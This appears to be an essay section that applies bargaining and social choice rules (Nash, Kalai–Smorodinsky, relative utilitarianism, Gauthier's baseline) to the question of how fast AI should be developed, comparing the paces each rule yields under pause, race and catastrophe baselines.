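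In place of independence, Kalai and Smorodinsky require monotonicity. If a change lets one party get at least as much as before at every level of utility the other might demand, that party must not end up worse off. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose two bargainers can give everything to either one of them (100 for one, 0 for the other), choose a plan that gives each 75, or use any lottery over these options. Nash's solution is the plan. Now replace it with a plan that gives the first bargainer 100 and the second 70. Whatever the first bargainer demands, the second can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But Nash's solution is now the new plan, so the second bargainer's utility falls from 75 to 70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both would rise from 75 to about 77.

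The Nash pace also depends on how many people want each pace. With ninety eager people and ten cautious ones, it is 0.36, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky pace is still 0.29, because that rule equalises the fraction of their largest possible gain that people get, regardless of how many want each pace.

Switching between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules moves the pace by at most 0.05, while switching the fallback from a pause to a race moves it by about 0.4 or more. If failing to agree leads to a mutual race, the pace is about 0.73 under Nash and 0.68 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. If it leads to the current course, both rules leave the pace at 0.80.

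### Adding utilities on a common range

Another way to remove the units is to add up utilities after rescaling each person's to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, as in Brandl's rule. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. Over all paces from 0 to 1, the cautious party's utility runs from −0.6 to 0.04, a range of 0.64, and the eager party's runs from 0 to 1. The sum to maximise is therefore

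(0.4x − x²)/0.64 + (2x − x²),

apart from a constant, and it is largest at a pace of about 0.51.

This rule does compare people, by stipulating that the step from worst to best is equally important for everyone. Someone with little at stake therefore counts as much as someone whose life depends on the outcome. The rule has no disagreement point and no veto, and at 0.51 the cautious party is worse off than under a pause.

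The result also depends on which options are on the list. If a law forbade paces above 0.8, the worst legal pace would be less bad for the cautious party, so her range would shrink and each unit of her utility would count for more. The pace would fall from 0.51 to 0.42. Adding a mutual race to the list would instead increase her range to 1.14 and raise the pace to 0.63, although nobody would choose the race. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, called this way of rescaling "extremely unsatisfactory" for that reason (recounted in Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026, *Quantifying Inefficiency*).

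Arrow's independence condition is stricter than Nash's. It requires that society's ranking of any two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Brandl gives an example of why one might relax it. One person values three options at 1, 0 and α, and another values them at 0, 1 and α. If α is close to 1, the third option is a good compromise, and if α is close to 0, it is barely better than each person's worst option. Under Arrow's condition, society must rank the options the same way in both cases, because neither person's ranking has changed. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens weakened the condition to allow for such differences, and showed in 1999 that only relative utilitarianism satisfies all their axioms.

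Gonczarowski and Segev answer Arrow's objection differently. They rescale each person's utility over only the Pareto efficient options, so adding or removing an option that is worse for everyone doesn't change the result. In the running example, the efficient paces run from 0.2 to 1. Each party's utility varies by 0.64 over that range, and the best pace is 0.60 whether or not a race is one of the options. Banning paces above 0.8 would still lower the best pace to 0.50, because the banned paces are efficient.

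Their six axioms lead to a measure of how far an option falls short of the best one, in average loss of rescaled utility per person. By this measure, the pace of 0.26 that results from a pause falls short by 0.18, and the current course of 0.80 by only 0.06. A cautious party would reply that the measure leaves out the fact that she never consented to the risk.

### Baselines when nobody knows what disagreement would bring

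In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the bargainers are moral theories in one person's mind, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Someone has to choose a disagreement point based on whether it gives sensible results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds.

One baseline is the anti-utopia point, which gives each party the utility of the option it likes least. In the running example, the cautious party's worst pace is 1 and the eager party's is 0, so the baseline is (−0.6, 0) and the Nash pace is about 0.53. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a reason to consider only Pareto efficient options, so that a terrible option nobody would choose can't shift the baseline. With this restriction, the eager party's worst pace is 0.2, which raises its baseline utility to 0.36 and the Nash pace to 0.60.

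Another possible disagreement point is the random dictator point, where a lottery decides whose favourite option everyone gets. With equal chances, the lottery is a coin toss between a pace of 0.2 and full speed. Her expected utility is −0.28 and his is 0.68. The average pace of 0.60 for certain is the Nash solution, and it leaves each of them better off by 0.16.

The third kind of baseline, such as "doing nothing", comes from outside the problem. It gives little guidance on the pace of AI development, because a developer might take "doing nothing" to mean a pause, while a government might take it to mean leaving developers alone.

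In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) choose an outcome that is one of the worst for everybody and call it the origin. Society then ranks its options by the product of people's gains over the origin. Gonczarowski and Segev quote Nakamura and Kaneko's example, in which everyone in society dies. AI makes such an origin unusually easy to imagine, but the running example gives no utility for it, so we have to assume one.

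In the earlier case where the parties differed only over the facts, each valued the benefits of full speed at 1 and a catastrophe at −10. On the scales of the running example, a catastrophe is worth −4 to the cautious party and −20 to the eager one. With these values as the baseline, the Nash pace is about 0.33.

The parties reached the same pace when they averaged their estimates of the risk. This happened because the baseline is far worse than any option under discussion, so each person's gain over it is nearly the same whichever option they choose. Multiplying the gains is then almost the same as dividing each person's utility by their distance from the catastrophe and adding the results. The rule therefore uses everyone's death as a common unit and treats it as equally bad for each person.

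Strangely, this means the cautious party could lose influence over the pace by caring more about a catastrophe. If she minded a catastrophe four times as much and thought it a quarter as likely, her preferences among paces would be exactly the same, but a catastrophe would be worth −16 to her and the pace would rise to about 0.55.

*Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen 2007) derives the baseline from the axioms instead of choosing it. When no disagreement outcome is given, versions of Nash's axioms select the agreement and reference point that together maximize the Nash product. In the running example, if the reference point can be any lottery over paces from 0 to 1, it is a 42% chance of full speed and a 58% chance of a pause, and the agreed pace is 0.50. The parties don't have to make threats, but they also can't refuse anything, and the cautious party is slightly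 worse off than under a pause.

| Rule | Pace with one cautious and one eager person | Pace with ten cautious and ninety eager people | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, from a pause | 0.26 | 0.36 | Someone can do worse when her possibilities improve |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, from a pause | 0.29 | 0.29 | Banning a pace nobody chose can change the result |
| Nash, from a catastrophe | 0.33 | 0.70 | Depends on how bad a catastrophe is for each person |
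| Relative utilitarianism | 0.51 | 0.88 | Listing an option nobody wants can change the result |
| Nash, from each person's worst pace | 0.53 | 0.79 | Listing an option nobody wants can change the result |
| Nash, from a random dictator | 0.60 | 0.92 | Banning someone's favourite pace can change the result |
| Sum of utilities rescaled over efficient paces | 0.60 | 0.92 | Banning an efficient pace can change the result |

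None of these rules requires a common unit of utility, but their results range from 0.26 to 0.60 for two people and from 0.29 to 0.92 for a hundred people.

### Is bargaining a good way to settle moral disagreement?

People who disagree about the pace of AI development often disagree about values, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's two main objections to bargaining between moral theories are relevant.

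First, the result depends on which decisions the parties bargain over together. Jenny finds two moral theories equally plausible. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people. The theories disagree on both choices, but under each theory one choice matters much more than the other.

| (Theory 1, Theory 2) | Kill one | Let two die |
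|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny settles the questions separately, Nash's solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she settles them together, with each theory's worst efficient option as the baseline, the solution is to let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that nobody can bargain over every decision in life at once, and that any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary.

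Negotiators over AI face the same choice. If they treat medical AI and military AI as separate topics, each side may fight for its preferred pace on both, even if one cares mostly about cures and the other mostly about weapons. The parties stuck at 0.8 could also reach a deal once they added land and electricity to the talks. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has some control over the pace.

Their other objection concerns risk. Suppose a donor is torn between two moral theories, one favouring a charity for poor people and the other a charity for animals. Under each theory, the value of a donation is proportional to the amount its favoured charity receives. Nash's solution is to split the donation. But a lottery that sends the whole sum to one charity, with odds matching the split, counts as equally good, because it has the same expected value as the split under each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt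 doubt that people who like to split donations would be just as happy with the lottery. In the same way, an agreement on AI that everyone thinks will turn out either wonderfully or disastrously can score as well as one that everyone thinks is safe.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of a rival approach. The rival approach puts the theories on a common scale, for instance by giving each the same range or variance, and then picks the option with the highest average rating. It is closely related to relative utilitarianism. In the version published in 2024, they left open whether bargaining or the rival approach is better.

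*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends the bargaining approach and proposes a different baseline. Its model is a market in which each moral theory holds a share of a person's resources that matches her confidence in it. If the theories make no deal, she spends each share as that theory recommends. A woman torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens would then divide her money between them.

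Trade matters when the theories' spending would otherwise cancel out. In one example, one theory favors more births and the other fewer. Without trade, equal amounts would go to fertility treatment and contraception, achieving nothing. Both theories assign some value to malaria nets, so the Nash solution is to spend everything on nets.

A pace can't be divided like money, since the cautious half of the world can't live at 0.2 while the eager half lives at 1. For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding matches its share, and they let the theories make contracts before the draw. In their example, a mine is flooding with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. One theory values a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, and the other values it a quarter as much. Saving the giraffes is worth 10 to both theories, and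 saving the canaries is worth 20 to the first and 5 to the second. A fair draw is therefore worth 15 to the first and 7.5 to the second. Leaving both shafts alone saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, which is worth 18 and 9. Both theories prefer this to the draw, so they agree to leave both shafts alone.

In the running example, equal tickets give the random dictator baseline and a pace of 0.60. If an eager delegation held 90% of the tickets and a cautious one 10%, they would agree on about 0.84. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about the lottery. If bargaining between the theories produces no contract, someone with 10% confidence in a theory that permits pushing a man in front of a trolley would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a variant in which the person does whatever the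 lottery was most likely to select.

In reply to the objection about grouping decisions, they suggest that a person should bargain over all the plans she can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions at once, so she should bargain over them together. Governments would similarly bargain over every issue they could commit to in one treaty. This is a principled answer, though governments could still disagree about what they can commit to.

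### Should threats count?

Several philosophers have argued that the likely result of failed talks is not a fair baseline, even if it is well defined.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), denied that giving to each according to his threat advantage could be a principle of justice. He discussed an example in which the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between two neighbours who can hear each other, Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist. Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17, because Matthew suffers less when both play. Rawls added that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke was playing, the same reasoning would let him play as often as he liked.

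Something similar could happen in a race. If the eager party lost nothing when both sides raced, his fallback would already be as good as his favourite pace, and the Nash solution would be full speed, however much the cautious party stood to lose. Rawls thought theories of bargaining lack a morally acceptable account of the starting point. His own theory also avoids comparing utilities, but does so by comparing people's shares of things everyone has reason to want, such as rights, opportunities and income.

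Amartya Sen made a related objection in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Workers facing unemployment may accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. Nash's solution may predict the wage correctly, but that gives us no reason to think the wage is fair. Sen also thought that judgements of fairness often need the comparisons between people that Nash's method leaves out.

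These objections apply when the Nash solution is used as a standard of fairness. A diplomat who wants to know which treaty a rival will sign still needs to know the rival's fallback, however unfair it is. The objections are strongest when the parties created the fallback themselves to gain from it, as when, before the talks begin, both threaten to race.

### Gauthier's limit on baselines

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to keep bargaining as the foundation of morality while making its starting point fairer. Under his rule, nobody may start bargaining with advantages he gained by making others worse off than they would have been without him. Someone who has robbed his neighbour, for example, can't treat the stolen goods as his own when the two start to bargain. Gauthier's reasoning is partly practical, since people who were coerced into a bad bargaining position have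 little reason to keep the agreement once the coercion stops.

This counts heavily against using a race as the baseline. In the unilateral race, the cautious party ends up with −1.4, and the eager party gets better terms only because he could harm her. Without that threat, he has no claim to a pace of 0.87.

Choosing a baseline to replace the race is harder. Alone, the cautious party would choose a pace of 0.2 and the eager party would choose full speed, so no single pace gives both what they would have had alone. We could let the eager party go as fast as he can without leaving the cautious party worse off than she would be under a pause. That sets the baseline, and therefore the agreement, at 0.40, and she gets none of the gains from cooperation. He could also object that a pause she enforces leaves him worse off than he would be without her, and so breaks the same rule.

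The dispute therefore depends on whether stopping someone from endangering others counts as harming him. Most of us would not say that villagers owe anything to a driver who is kept from speeding through their village, but we would hesitate if he were driving an ambulance.

Gauthier's bargaining rule differs from Nash's. He measured each party's concession as a fraction of what it could have gained, and thought rational bargainers would make the largest concession as small as possible. With two parties, this gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky result. If failing to agree means a pause, the parties would settle on 0.29, each conceding 22% of its possible gain.

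### The case for a pause as the fair baseline

A simple argument for a pause is that nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their consent. In Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, the surgeon would need the consent of the patient on the table, even if the other patients on the ward were willing. Developing frontier AI amounts to operating on everyone at once, so on this view everyone should be able to refuse. A pause as the disagreement point gives each person that power.

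Taken literally, the principle would forbid too much, since drivers, airlines and power stations all impose some risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. Defenders can restrict the principle to risks that are large, irreversible and shared by everyone, and a 10% chance of extinction would qualify under any sensible threshold. But the parties disagree about the size of the risk, and an eager party who puts it at one in a million could accept the restricted principle and deny that it applies.

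The main reply is that a pause would also lead to deaths. Bostrom's figure of about 62 million deaths a year includes many from diseases that better AI might help to cure. If a year of faster development would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's pause would lead to about 6 million more deaths. A 0.08% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive would lead to about the same number on average. Someone who thinks the pause would lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points should therefore expect it to save lives on balance, while someone who thinks researchers would learn nothing from it should expect more deaths. This calculation also compares people, because it counts each life equally, but it needs no common scale for utility.

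A defender of the consent principle can answer that killing people is morally different from failing to save them. A patient who dies while development is paused dies of her disease, whereas someone who dies in an AI catastrophe is killed by what others chose to build. People who reject that distinction, including many utilitarians, will think that a pause also has victims who haven't consented to it.

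The deaths during a pause also affect its role as a baseline. If the talks succeed, nobody has to live through the pause, so the harm it would do is not enough reason to reject it as the fallback. How that harm is shared does matter. A pause protects the cautious from threats by the eager, but it also lets the cautious benefit from the desperation of people who may die before the talks end.

### Is a pause just the status quo in disguise?

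A pause appeals to people partly because it looks like the absence of a decision. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check whether people favour an option merely because it is the status quo. Someone who thinks that both increasing and reducing some quantity would be bad should explain why the present level is best. If she has no explanation, we can suspect status quo bias.

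Neither party in the running example fails this test over the current course of 0.8, because she wants to go slower and he wants to go faster. The test is harder to pass for someone who treats today's level of AI capability as the natural place to stop. If that person would also want companies to withdraw their newest models and go back to those of a few years ago, the person's baseline should be a rollback. Otherwise, the person needs a reason why capability should stay where it is.

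Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which might be adapted to AI as follows. Suppose a fault is about to make every existing model gradually less capable, and engineers can offset the loss by installing an improvement. Most people who rely on the models would want the improvement. Later the fault disappears by itself, and the improved models become more capable than today's. Someone who wouldn't then remove the improvement has accepted a level of capability she would have refused as a deliberate step forward.

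Bostrom and Ord allow that there can be good answers, such as the cost of the transition or the risk of an untested change. The argument from risk is serious for AI. Hundreds of millions of people have used existing models, which gives some evidence about how those models behave, but nobody has comparable evidence about much more capable ones. The cautious party can therefore defend a pause without favouring the present for its own sake. But her defence depends on how dangerous the next models are, which is one of the things the parties disagree about.
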